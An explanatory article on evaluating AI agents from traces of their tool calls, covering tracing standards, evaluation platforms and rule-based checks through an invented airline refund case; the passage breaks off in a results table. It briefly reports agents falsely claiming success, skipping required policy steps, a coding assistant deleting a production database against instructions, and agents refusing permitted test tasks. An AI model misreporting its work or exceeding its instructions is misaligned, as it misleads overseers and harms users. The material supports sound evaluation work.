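# Evaluating AI agents from traces of their tool calls: methods, platforms and limits

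## Agents, tool calls and traces

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query, a web search or a payment function, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and operate computers. An agent's final answer is weak evidence of what it did, so developers use software to record each step. The record of one attempt is called a trace. People, programs or other language models can score traces, and developers use the scores to help decide which model to use, what to fix and whether an agent is ready for customers.

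Most tests of agents still report only whether each attempt passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that a single result leaves out the actions and reasoning behind it. A coding agent that fixes a bug may have worked out the fault or copied the patch from the project's history, and it would pass either way. A trace can show which it did. It is harder to tell how much a scored trace reveals about an agent's reliability, which depends partly on how the trace is produced.

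### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot look up a booking or send money. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold: the prompts, the tools and the control loop around the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the AI company's documentation for its Claude models, describes a strict division of labour, in which the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. The loop runs like this:

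1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool, including its name and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. The scaffold extracts the arguments and runs the function.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
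5. The model replies again, and the cycle repeats until something stops it.

OpenAI documents the same cycle for its own models.

Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. On its second turn it reads two files, and on its third it edits one of them and runs the tests again. All three pass, so the model writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

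The loop can also end before the model has finished. Kirgis and colleagues list a step limit, a timeout and a cap on spending as the usual causes. With a limit of two turns, the run above would have stopped before the edit, and the developer would have received an error code and no closing message. A trace cut short this way doesn't show whether the agent was about to succeed.

Some other features of the loop affect how to read a trace. A tool call in a trace is only a request, and the scaffold may reject it. In Anthropic's kit, the model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Anthropic's servers run certain tools, such as web search, and the developer's software is usually notified of those calls after they have run. In long runs, the kit replaces older messages with a summary, which can drop instructions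 from the start of the conversation. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, it receives only the second agent's final response.

### An invented case: the airline refund

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's agent at 3 p.m. and asks it to cancel booking K7Q2MD and refund the fare. The agent has four tools. Two only read data. `get_booking` returns a booking's details, and `check_policy` returns the refund rules for a fare type, which the agent has no other way to learn. The other two, `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund`, change the airline's records.

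A careful clerk would look up the booking, check the rules, cancel and then refund. The designer of the test therefore writes down four expected calls, in this order: `get_booking`, `check_policy`, `cancel_booking`, `issue_refund`. Such a list is a reference trajectory. The agent does something else:

| Step | Tool call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_booking` | booking: K7Q2MD | status: confirmed; fare: basic; price: $240; bought: today, 09:10 |
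| 2 | `get_booking` | booking: K7Q2MD | the same as in step 1 |
| 3 | `cancel_booking` | booking: K7Q2MD | status: cancelled |
| 4 | `issue_refund` | booking: K7Q2MD; amount: $240 | status: accepted |

It then tells the customer that the booking is cancelled and that $240 is on its way back to the card.

The repeated lookup wasted a call but did no harm. The missing policy check is more serious, even though the refund was correct in this case. The airline refunds basic fares in full within 24 hours of purchase, and this customer had bought the ticket about six hours earlier. If the customer had bought it two days earlier, the same calls would have refunded $240 that the airline did not owe.

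### The vocabulary of evaluation

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines terms that fit this case well. A task is the customer's request together with the criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at the task, and evaluators run several because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. The trace is the complete record of a trial, including the model's messages, its tool calls, their results and any recorded reasoning. The table above shows only the tool calls from a trace. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which for the refund means the entries in the airline's booking and payment databases. A grader scores some aspect of the trial, and one task may have several graders. The harness is the software that runs the trials, records them, applies the graders and adds up the results.

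Confusingly, Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness". The guide notes that a test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, which is easy to forget when reading a table of model scores. For this purpose, the same model with a different set of tools is a different agent.

Many evaluators say "transcript" or "log" where others say "trace". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use, including timestamps, token counts and error codes. Tracing platforms store much of this information in timed entries called spans.

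Real traces are far longer than four rows. The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models, and many of the traces were as long as a novel. Some failures had little to do with skill. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. A pass rate does not separate such attempts from those in which the agent tried and could not find the answer.

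### What the agent reports and what happened

Outcome needs the most care of these terms. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its trial by saying "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's message is part of the trace, and a grader that checks only that message would pass the agent even if it had booked nothing.

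Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and counts it in public runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of 1,797 airline runs, 393 failed, and in 45% of those failures the agent's closing message announced a completed action. In one example, the agent confirms a changed reservation and a refund of $686, but the database has no record of it. Advani identified the cases by the wording of the closing message and the benchmark's verdict that the end state was wrong. This method would also count an agent that refunded the wrong sum and then announced the refund, so the 45% probably includes actions done incorrectly as well as invented ones.

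Newer models have since replaced those in Advani's runs, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the problem persists. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that control robots by writing code, and each agent must state at the end whether it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two systems built on Claude Opus models did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs. Each system made 75 attempts, so a different outcome in a few of them would change these percentages noticeably. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) isolates one way false reports arise, in which a tool call fails and the model then describes a result it never observed.

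In the refund case, a grader has three pieces of evidence. The closing message is the weakest. The "accepted" result of step 4 is better because it comes from the payment system, but it shows only that the system accepted the request. The strongest evidence is a query to the payment database after the trial, which shows whether the refund exists.

### What evaluators can score, and with what

An evaluator can score the outcome, the path the agent took to reach it, or the spread of results over repeated trials. The refund trial passes on outcome because the booking is cancelled and the payment database holds one refund of the right amount. It fails on path if the evaluator requires the agent to follow the reference trajectory. One trial cannot measure spread, because the agent might skip the policy check every time or one time in fifty. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75%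 of single trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in three out of three.

Evaluators disagree about how much the steps an agent takes should count. Anthropic generally recommends grading what the agent produced. It advises against checking for particular calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, "failed" a flight-booking task in tau2-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

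Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, give the best reason to look at the path anyway. They re-examined trials that τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had marked as successes. Depending on the model and type of task, between 27% and 78% were what they call corrupt successes, in which the agent reached the right end state but broke a rule along the way. The refund trial is one of these. Even 27% is too high for an airline to ignore, though the range needs some caution because a language model did most of the judging and the violations include misstatements to the customer as well as forbidden or missing steps.

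The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Anthropic's warning concerns rigid sequences. A rule that `check_policy` must come before `issue_refund` is much less strict than requiring a match with all four expected calls. It allows the harmless second lookup and still catches the real fault. Anthropic's own example of a refund test includes requirements of this kind: the agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and send a confirmation.

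The guide distinguishes scoring by code, by models and by people. Code can query the payment database or search the trace for a call to `check_policy`. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject valid work that departs from the expected pattern. A model judge is a language model that scores a trace, usually against a set of written criteria called a rubric. It can assess things that code handles badly, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly, but it costs more, may give different verdicts on the same trace, and needs checking against human judgement. Human experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators tend to save them for calibrating model judges and for cases where the criteria are in doubt.

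Many tests combine graders, and the result can depend on how they are combined. If every grader must pass, the refund trial fails because of the missing check. If the evaluator adds up weighted scores and sets a threshold, a correct outcome and a polite message may be enough for the trial to pass.

### What reliability means

An agent's reliability is how often it does its task correctly under the conditions of use, how consistently it does so, and how serious the worst consequences are. A success rate measures only the first of these. Suppose an airline tests two agents, and each handles 90 of 100 refund requests correctly. One always fails on group bookings, and the other fails at random. The airline can send group bookings to its staff and let the first agent handle the rest, but it can't do the same with the second because it can't predict which requests will fail.

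In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw a fuller account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into consistency across identical runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm a failure does. They measure all four separately from the success rate because a highly capable system can still be unreliable. The changed conditions they consider are ordinary ones, such as a tool that times out, a database that returns its fields in another order, or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of the test's original wording, "cancel my subscription".

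They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still look fine on average. In one of their examples, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

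## What tracing platforms record and offer

To judge an agent's reliability from traces, an evaluator needs software that records them. The usual recording method comes from web engineering and predates AI agents.

### Distributed tracing

When a customer opens an airline's booking page, the request may pass through a dozen programs on different machines. One checks the login, another looks up fares, another fetches the seat map. If the page takes eight seconds to load, each program's log covers only its own part of the delay, and distributed tracing joins the parts. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a distributed trace as a record of the path a single request takes through several services. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for such records and the code libraries that produce them. Most commercial monitoring tools accept the format.

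A trace consists of spans. As OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, each span covers one operation, such as a database query, and has a name, a start time and an end time. It also has attributes, which are named values such as a server's address, and identifiers that place it among the other spans:

- The trace ID is the same in every span that belongs to one request.
- The span ID is unique to the span.
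- The parent ID is the span ID of the operation that started this one. The root span, which covers the whole request, has no parent.

A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree of operations even when the spans come from different machines. For this to work, each service has to pass the trace ID and its own span ID to the next service it calls. If a service doesn't pass them on, everything downstream appears as a separate trace with no link to the first.

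An agent's run starts model calls and tool calls, and a tool call may start further operations in, say, a payment system. Traces already recorded operations nested in this way, so developers could use the same kind of record for agents and only had to agree on names for the new operations.

### Names for model and tool calls

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI provide standard names for the operations in a trace. Without them, one developer might label a span "tool" and another "function", and a search for the first label would miss the second. A recent version lists nine operations. Most agent traces consist largely of `invoke_agent` (a run of the agent), `chat` (a call to the model) and `execute_tool` (a tool call). The others cover less common steps, such as creating an agent on a remote service or retrieving documents from a search system.

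The tree below shows the invented airline refund in these terms. The timings are also invented, and the notes on the right are explanations, not part of the spans.

```
invoke_agent airline_assistant            9.0 s
├── chat                                  1.4 s   requests get_booking
├── execute_tool get_booking              0.1 s
├── chat                                  1.2 s   requests get_booking again
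├── execute_tool get_booking              0.1 s
├── chat                                  1.5 s   requests cancel_booking
├── execute_tool cancel_booking           0.3 s
├── chat                                  1.3 s   requests issue_refund
├── execute_tool issue_refund             0.6 s
│   └── POST /refunds (payment system)    0.5 s
└── chat                                  2.4 s   writes the closing message
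```

The agent's own software produces ten of these spans, and the payment system produces the indented one. The indented span appears only if the airline has also instrumented the payment system (added code that makes it emit spans) and the agent's software passes the trace ID to that system. This span is useful because it comes from outside the agent, though a query to the payment database is stronger evidence.

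OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also lets the `invoke_agent` span record facts about the whole run, including the agent's name and version, a conversation ID, the model requested, the model that replied, and the number of tokens used. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and providers charge by them. Without the version, nobody can later tell which traces came from before a change to the prompt. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider name may be wrong, because many companies offer their models through an interface that OpenAI designed and the instrumentation can't always identify the actual provider.

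### What a tool span contains by default

A developer who switches on standard instrumentation may expect to see everything the agent read and wrote. The default is much sparser. These are the main attributes of the span for step 4 of the refund, with the level of requirement that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each one:

| Attribute | Value in the refund run | Requirement |
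|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | an identifier for this call | recommended if available |
| `error.type` | absent | required if the operation ended in an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | booking: K7Q2MD; amount: $240 | opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | status: accepted | opt-in |

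Under the default settings, the trace shows that the agent made two booking lookups, cancelled a booking and issued a refund, and it contains no span for a policy check. An evaluator can use it to test the rule that `check_policy` must come before `issue_refund`, but cannot establish from it that the agent refunded $240 or that both lookups concerned the same booking. The trace also omits the closing message, so a search like Advani's for false claims of success would not be possible.

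OpenTelemetry justifies this default by citing storage costs, regulation, and the fact that engineers who monitor a system's performance often aren't allowed to see its users' data. It suggests recording messages directly on spans where privacy rules allow, for example in testing before release. For live systems, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. The text still had a to-do note in place of a common format for these references. An evaluator who receives only the spans may therefore see the structure of a run but have no standard way to find the messages.

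According to software developer Dan Holloran, in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026), a single setting controls whether instrumentation captures content, and the default is "no content". A developer can change it to put content on spans, in separate event records, or in both. The change isn't retroactive, so if the airline discovers a run of wrong refunds in March and only then turns capture on, its February traces will still have no amounts.

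A span's status describes the operation, not the agent's task. OpenTelemetry allows three values: Unset, Error and Ok. Unset is the default and means that the operation finished without an error, while Ok means that a developer has marked it as successful. If the agent had refunded $420 by mistake, the payment system would have processed the request normally and the span would have shown no error, just like the one in the tree. Even a refused refund can show no error if the payment system returns "status: declined" as an ordinary reply and the instrumentation reacts only to exceptions.

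The span for a model call should cover the whole call, including automatic retries, so a call that fails twice and then succeeds appears as one slow span. This rule is sensible for measuring how long customers wait, but it removes part of the evidence needed to study how an agent copes with faults.

Busy companies may also store only some of their traces. The code that selects them, called a sampler, often runs when a span starts, so OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation set the operation and provider names at that moment. The sampler has no information yet about whether the run will fail, so keeping one trace in ten loses about nine in ten of the rare failures. A company can avoid this by paying to hold each trace until it is complete and selecting then.

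### An unsettled standard

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry (2026) opened a separate repository for them in May, and it had 123 open issues by the end of that month. According to Holloran, everything in the repository was still labeled "Development" as of December 4, 2026, so names can change. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of their instrumentation and not to build a dashboard they can't rename.

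Such changes have already been frequent. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how spans store the conversation, because the old method produced many small events that were hard to search. Release 1.38 added a standard event for evaluation results, so that a score can be kept with its trace. Release 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools.

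OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing instrumentation to keep emitting the version of its naming conventions they already used by default and to offer the latest one as an option. This avoids suddenly breaking people's dashboards, but two correctly instrumented agents can then describe the same step differently. Some tools also add their own names. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions*, the manual of an open-source evaluation tool, describes spans that carry the tool's own attributes alongside OpenTelemetry's where an official convention exists. Arize, which makes two tracing platforms, maintains another set of names called OpenInference, which records a tool's name under `tool.name` instead of `gen_ai.tool.name`.

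These differences in naming can make an evaluation wrong. Suppose the airline writes a check that looks for `check_policy` under `gen_ai.tool.name`, then moves to a framework that stores the name under `tool.name`. The check will find no policy lookups and mark every trial as failed, including those in which the agent did everything right. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents one remedy: rewriting the attributes of incoming telemetry into the standard form before storing it, though someone still has to notice that the names differ.

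Fields with the same name can also record different quantities. Providers let developers reuse the stored beginning of a prompt at a discount, and Holloran points out that they count these cached tokens differently. OpenAI includes them in its prompt figure, while Anthropic reports them separately from input tokens. The difference is large for agents, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, and most of it is a repeat. If 9,000 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt come from the cache, copying each provider's field into the trace would record 10,000 for OpenAI's model and 1,000 for Anthropic's. Under the convention, the field should hold the full total, so instrumentation for Anthropic's models has to add the cached and uncached tokens together before recording them.

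Instrumenting each new framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project's developers have been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. Software checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

### Traces from the model provider

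Until recently, developers building on Claude models generally had to add instrumentation themselves or use a platform's library. On October 14, 2026, Anthropic began a public beta in which its own systems produce the traces. *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an export of every agent turn, model call and tool use, with timings, token counts and identifiers, to any tool that accepts OpenTelemetry data. Anthropic's code libraries export traces automatically. For agents that Anthropic hosts, and for direct calls to its models, the developer must first enter a destination. The initial list of destinations included Langfuse, LangSmith, Braintrust and Arize. Daws (2026), in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, reported the addition of MLflow three weeks later.

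The export should help with tools that run on Anthropic's servers, where a developer's own instrumentation can record little. Traces still differ between Claude products. According to Anthropic's support pages, telemetry from Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, omits prompts, responses and tool inputs by default. Anthropic says that spans from Claude's add-in for office documents contain prompts but not the text of replies, and that every tool provided through an MCP connector appears as `mcp_tool`. If the airline's `check_policy` were such a tool, a rule that looks for it by name would not work on those traces.

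### One trace through a platform

A tracing platform stores spans, displays them and lets people attach judgements to them. LangSmith, a commercial platform from the company LangChain, offers a fairly typical set of functions, which the refund run can illustrate.

The airline's developers can capture traces with one of LangSmith's integrations, which automatically trace common model providers and agent frameworks, or by adding tracing code by hand. They can also attach tags and metadata, such as the agent's version, and later filter traces by them. Automatic tracing can miss tools that the airline's own code runs directly. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for these tools themselves, since a policy check that ran without a span would look the same in the trace as one that was skipped.

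**Storage and viewing.** LangChain's *Observability concepts* describes a hierarchy in which a project contains traces, and each trace contains individual steps. LangSmith calls a step a "run", which is confusing because evaluators usually use that word for a whole attempt. The viewer shows the steps as a tree, so a developer who opens the refund trace can quickly see the repeated lookup. The missing policy check is harder to spot because the developer has to know that it should be there.

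**Scores.** LangSmith stores a judgement as "feedback", which can be a number or a category. It may come from code, a model judge, a reviewer or the customer. LangChain also provides rules that select traces using a filter and a sampling rate, then perform an action on them. One of its examples sends 70% of the runs that users rated 0 to a model judge that looks for vague answers. A rule can also add traces to a test set or a queue for human review. The airline might use one to send its staff every trace that contains `issue_refund` but no `check_policy`.

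**Human review.** In LangSmith, reviewers use a rubric to assess selected traces in an "annotation queue". They can review a whole conversation as well as a single step, which would matter if the customer had asked for the refund in one message and given the booking code in the next. In the refund example, the reviewer marks the outcome as correct and the policy check as missing.

The developers can now save the case to a test dataset, a collection of inputs paired with outputs. This is one of the main attractions of the platforms, because real requests are odder than the ones designers invent. However, the stored output is what the agent did, so unless someone corrects it, a refund without a policy check will count as the correct answer. Booking K7Q2MD is also now cancelled, so the same request would run against a different database, and two days later the full refund would no longer be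 due. Worse, a rerun connected to the live payment tool could send real money. The trace preserves the request and the replies but does not restore the airline's records, so the developers have to build a copy of the database with the booking in its original state and the clock set to 3 p.m.

Langfuse, another platform, documents a method called single-step evaluation that avoids some of this work. The developer tests one decision in isolation and checks whether the agent takes the expected next action. For the refund, the developer would give the model the conversation up to the first `get_booking` result and look at which tool it requests. The stored trace contains everything the model needs to read, so no tool has to run. The method can't show what the agent would have done afterwards.

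**Rerunning and comparing.** Suppose the developers add an instruction to the prompt to check the refund rules first. They run the old and new versions on the dataset, and each trial produces a new trace with scores. LangChain's *Continuously improve agent quality* describes a view that puts the results of different prompts, models or agents side by side. When a numerical score is hard to define, people can compare the traces directly. LangChain automatically pairs the runs from two experiments, and a reviewer chooses A, B or "equal" for each rubric item. If the new version passes 47 cases and the old one 45, the difference may be luck, and the developers can't tell from a side-by-side view unless they repeat the trials.

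### How the platforms differ

Five widely used platforms support broadly this cycle, under different names:

| Platform | How developers can get it | Name for one step | Name for an attached judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | commercial service | run | feedback |
| Langfuse | open source, with paid hosting | observation | score |
| Arize Phoenix | free to run on one's own servers | span | annotation |
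| MLflow | open source | span | assessment |
| Braintrust | commercial service | span | score |

The larger difference for an evaluator may be where a trace begins and ends. Langfuse's *Core Concepts* groups observations into traces and traces into sessions. In its documentation for AX, the commercial counterpart to Phoenix, Arize compares a session to a conversation and a trace to one turn of it, with one user input and one output. An evaluator's trial often corresponds to the whole session. If the agent checks the refund rules in its first turn and issues the refund in its third, a grader given one trace at a time will find no policy check with the refund and wrongly report a violation.

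Langfuse gives the most explicit advice on which kind of grader to use. It recommends tests on datasets before a release and on a sample of live traffic afterwards. Like Anthropic, it divides grading between code, model judges and people, but it uses human annotation to calibrate the code checks as well as the judges. It also supports comparing an agent's tool calls with an expected sequence, either strictly or leniently. This comparison shows where the agent departed from the expected sequence, which may not be where the error occurred, so Langfuse overstates its value in an example that says it "pinpoints exactly" where the failure behind a wrong final answer occurred. If the check looked only at tool names, an agent that made all the expected calls in order but refunded the wrong amount would pass.

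MLflow began in 2018 as a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, and it suits teams that already record their model training there. It separates feedback, which is a judgement of what the agent did, from expectations, which record what it should have done. A reviewer of the refund trace could record the missing policy check as an expectation, and a test built from the trace would then require that check. Braintrust is organised around experiments. Each experiment runs the agent on a dataset, applies a set of scoring functions, and shows which cases improved and which got worse. Phoenix also offers datasets and experiments. Its main appeal, which Langfuse and MLflow share, is that an airline can run it on its own machines and need not send customers' messages to another company.

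For most teams, these differences probably matter less than the quality of the instrumentation and test cases. OpenTelemetry spans are fairly easy to move between platforms, but scores, rubrics and datasets are harder to move because each platform structures them differently.

### Tools for reading benchmark traces

The commercial platforms grew out of monitoring live software, where traces arrive continuously and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers who run benchmarks instead have thousands of finished traces, each with a task description and a score, and want to know whether the scores measure what they appear to measure.

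The AI Security Institute created Inspect, an open-source harness for running such tests. For each evaluation, Inspect logs the messages, model calls, tool calls and scores from every trial, and it includes a viewer. The tasks are artificial and involve no customers, so there is little reason to leave content out of the logs. A reader can usually see the arguments, the tool results and the grader's verdict in one place, which the default OpenTelemetry span does not allow.

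Reading every trace this way would take too long, so researchers can use a companion tool, Inspect Scout, to run "scanners" over large collections of traces. A scanner can be code that searches each trace for a pattern, or a question about each trace that a language model answers. Researchers use scanners to look for broken test environments, signs that the agent suspected it was in a test, and refusals like those in the institute's hacking exercises.

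Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, is better suited to a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. The user describes a behaviour in plain language, a model searches the traces for examples, and the tool groups similar ones. Someone reading the airline's traces might ask for cases where the agent acted without confirming a rule, look at the groups, and refine the description. The first version, released in 2025, also let users alter a trace partway through and rerun the agent from that point. Rerunning the agent gives stronger evidence than reading the trace, because it can test whether an earlier step affected the result.

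The two families of tools are becoming less distinct. Tracing platforms now offer datasets and experiments, and benchmark researchers can apply their scanners to traces from live agents. Both increasingly rely on language models to read the traces.

### Functions and accuracy

The manuals are good evidence that these functions exist and of what a user has to supply, but not of how accurate the scores are. LangSmith can send a sample of traces to a model judge and store the verdicts, but the airline cannot learn from those verdicts alone how often the judge would overlook a skipped policy check. To find out, its own staff would have to grade some of the same traces and count their disagreements with the judge, which is in effect what Langfuse means by calibration.

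The gap matters most when companies use scores to decide how much an agent may do. In its announcement, Anthropic tells agent developers, "Review its traces, then widen its access as it proves reliable." If the review misses one violation in three, an agent can appear reliable enough to issue larger refunds while still skipping the policy check.

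## Fixed checks on paths, rules and end states

A code-based grader returns the same result for the same trace every time. Evaluators can use one to compare the trace with a full list of expected calls, test it against a rule about particular calls, or check the database after the run. In each case, the hard part is writing down the right answer beforehand.

### Matching a trace against a reference trajectory

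AgentEvals, an open-source package from LangChain, compares an agent's calls with a reference trajectory. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four modes, which give these results for the airline refund:

| Mode | What the run must contain | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| strict | the same messages and tool calls as the reference, in the same order | fails at step 2 |
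| unordered | the same tool calls, in any order | fails: one call missing, one extra |
| subset | no tool calls other than those in the reference | passes |
| superset | every tool call in the reference; extra calls allowed | fails: no `check_policy` |

The faulty run passes in subset mode because that mode only looks for calls the agent should not have made. Skipping a call can't break it, and an agent that did nothing at all would pass too. (LangChain's wording leaves open whether two identical lookups can both match the single `get_booking` in the reference. If they can't, the run fails, but for the harmless repeat and not for the missing policy check.)

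Superset mode has the opposite weakness. An agent that made all four expected calls and then issued the $240 refund a second time would pass. Neither superset nor unordered mode checks order, so an agent that refunded the money before reading the rules would also pass.

LangChain suggests strict mode for procedures such as a policy lookup before an authorisation, but strict mode checks much more than the order of those two steps. It compares messages as well as tool calls, although the wording of the messages may differ. An agent that asked the customer "Shall I cancel it now?" would add a message and presumably fail.

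By default, two calls match only if they name the same tool and have identical arguments. The reference for the refund therefore needs the booking code and the amount as well as the four tool names, and a refund of $420 would not match it. Exact comparison is too strict for text that a model words freely. In an example from the package's manual, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *agentevals*, a weather tool receives "san francisco" where the reference has "San Francisco". A developer can set the package to ignore arguments, to accept a call that has only some of the expected arguments or some extra ones, or to use a different comparison for each tool. The airline might require an exact match on the booking code and the amount but ignore the free-text reason.

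This default has changed. In an older manual, preserved in GitHub's *AgentEvals*, strict mode allowed arguments to differ, so the $420 refund would have passed. The newer manual still includes an example in which "SF" matches "San Francisco" under the default settings. The example contradicts the manual's rule and is probably left over from the old version. Anyone who relies on such a check should test it on a run with a wrong amount to see whether the run fails.

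### Scoring a partial match

All four modes return a pass or a fail. For a finer score, an evaluator can count matching calls, pairing each call the agent made with at most one call in the reference:

- Precision is the number of matched calls divided by the number of calls the agent made.
- Recall is the number of matched calls divided by the number of calls in the reference.

The agent in the refund run made four calls. Three match calls in the reference, but the second lookup has none left to match, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The agent made three of the four calls in the reference, so recall is also 0.75.

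Neither number shows which call is missing. Suppose another agent looks up the booking, checks the policy twice, cancels the booking and stops. It also scores 0.75 on both measures, but its customer has lost the flight and received no money. Both measures also ignore order, so an agent that makes the four expected calls in reverse scores 1.0 on both.

An edit distance takes order into account by adding up the weighted edits needed to turn one list of calls into the other. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one as part of a reward for training agents. It adds 1 for each call inserted, deleted or replaced and 0.5 for the right tool with the wrong arguments, then converts the total distance *d* into a score of e^(−*d*). The refund run is one replacement away from the reference, so it scores about 0.37. An agent that made all four calls but refunded $2,400 instead of $240 would have a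 distance of 0.5 and a higher score, about 0.61, even though its mistake is more expensive.

Worse, a good run can score below a bad one. Suppose the airline adds a `get_booking_with_rules` tool, which returns a booking together with the refund rules for its fare. An agent calls it, sees that a full refund is due, cancels the booking and issues the refund. This correct run takes only three calls but fails strict matching at the first step. It also fails in the other three modes, because it makes one call that isn't in the reference and omits two that are. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4, so it ranks below the run that never looked at the policy. The airline could write a second reference trajectory, but it might need another each time it changed its tools or an agent found a new route.

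LangChain's *LLM Evaluation Framework* lists the work of building reference trajectories among the drawbacks of scoring paths, and advises teams with an early prototype to start by checking outputs. It recommends path checks where the choice or order of steps affects correctness. In its example, which is also a refund, the message "refund processed" looks the same whether or not the agent verified the customer's identity. That is a good reason to check for the verification step, which a rule can do without listing the other steps.

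### Rules about the order of calls

AgentLTL is a language for writing such rules. Elkoussy and Perez derived it from linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what happens before, after or until something else. A program evaluates each rule on the recorded trace, without rerunning the agent. It treats the trace as a list of calls numbered from 0, each with a tool name, arguments and a result. In the refund run, `get_booking` is at positions 0 and 1, `cancel_booking` at 2 and `issue_refund` at 3.

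The rule that the policy check comes before the cancellation looks like this:

```
Before(check_policy, cancel_booking)
```

The program finds the position where each tool first occurs and tests whether the first tool's position is lower than the second's. `Before` is false if either position is undefined. `cancel_booking` first occurs at position 2, but `check_policy` never occurs, so its position is undefined and the run breaks the rule.

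This treatment of missing calls causes a problem. If a customer only asks what the refund rules are, a good agent checks the policy, answers and cancels nothing. `Before` is false for that run as well, because there is no cancellation. The rule needs a condition:

```
Called(cancel_booking) → Before(check_policy, cancel_booking)
```

If the agent cancels a booking, it must have checked the policy first. The run where the customer has a question now passes this rule, while the refund run still fails it.

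An agent can still easily satisfy this rule without behaving well. `Before` compares only first occurrences, so if a customer cancels two bookings with different fares, a single policy check before the first cancellation is enough for both. An agent could also pass after reading that no refund is due and paying one anyway. AgentLTL lets a developer write tighter rules that refer to arguments, results and counts, apply to every item in a list, or call the developer's own functions. The airline could require that, before every refund, a policy check returned "refundable" for that booking's fare. Writing such a rule takes more code and knowledge of the business, and Elkoussy and Perez did not study how mistakes in the rules affect the scores.

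To grade a trace on several rules, AgentLTL gives each rule a weight. The compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. Suppose the airline has three rules: check the policy before cancelling (weight 3), cancel before refunding (weight 3), and refund the price paid (weight 1). The refund run breaks only the first, so it scores 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. If the airline lowered the first weight to 1, the same run would score 0.80. So although the verdict on each rule is objective, the score also depends on someone's judgment of how much each rule matters.

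Software can also enforce some rules by refusing a bad call before it runs. If the agent must check the policy before calling `cancel_booking`, the software can refuse a cancellation requested without that check, because checking afterward would not undo the violation. Software can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually send a confirmation this way, because the agent might still send one until the run ends.

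Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure. The tools did whole-number arithmetic and had uninformative names such as `tool_a`. In one procedure, the agent had to fetch a list of numbers, send even ones to one tool and odd ones to another, and add up the results. The correct traces had 2 to 50 calls. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first setting, the software only scored the finished trace. In the second, called block-and-warn, it refused a call that broke a rule and sent the agent a warning, but allowed the call if the agent immediately repeated it.

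| Model | Correct answers | Compliance | Full-order checks passed | Compliance with block-and-warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% | 0.823 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% | 0.891 |
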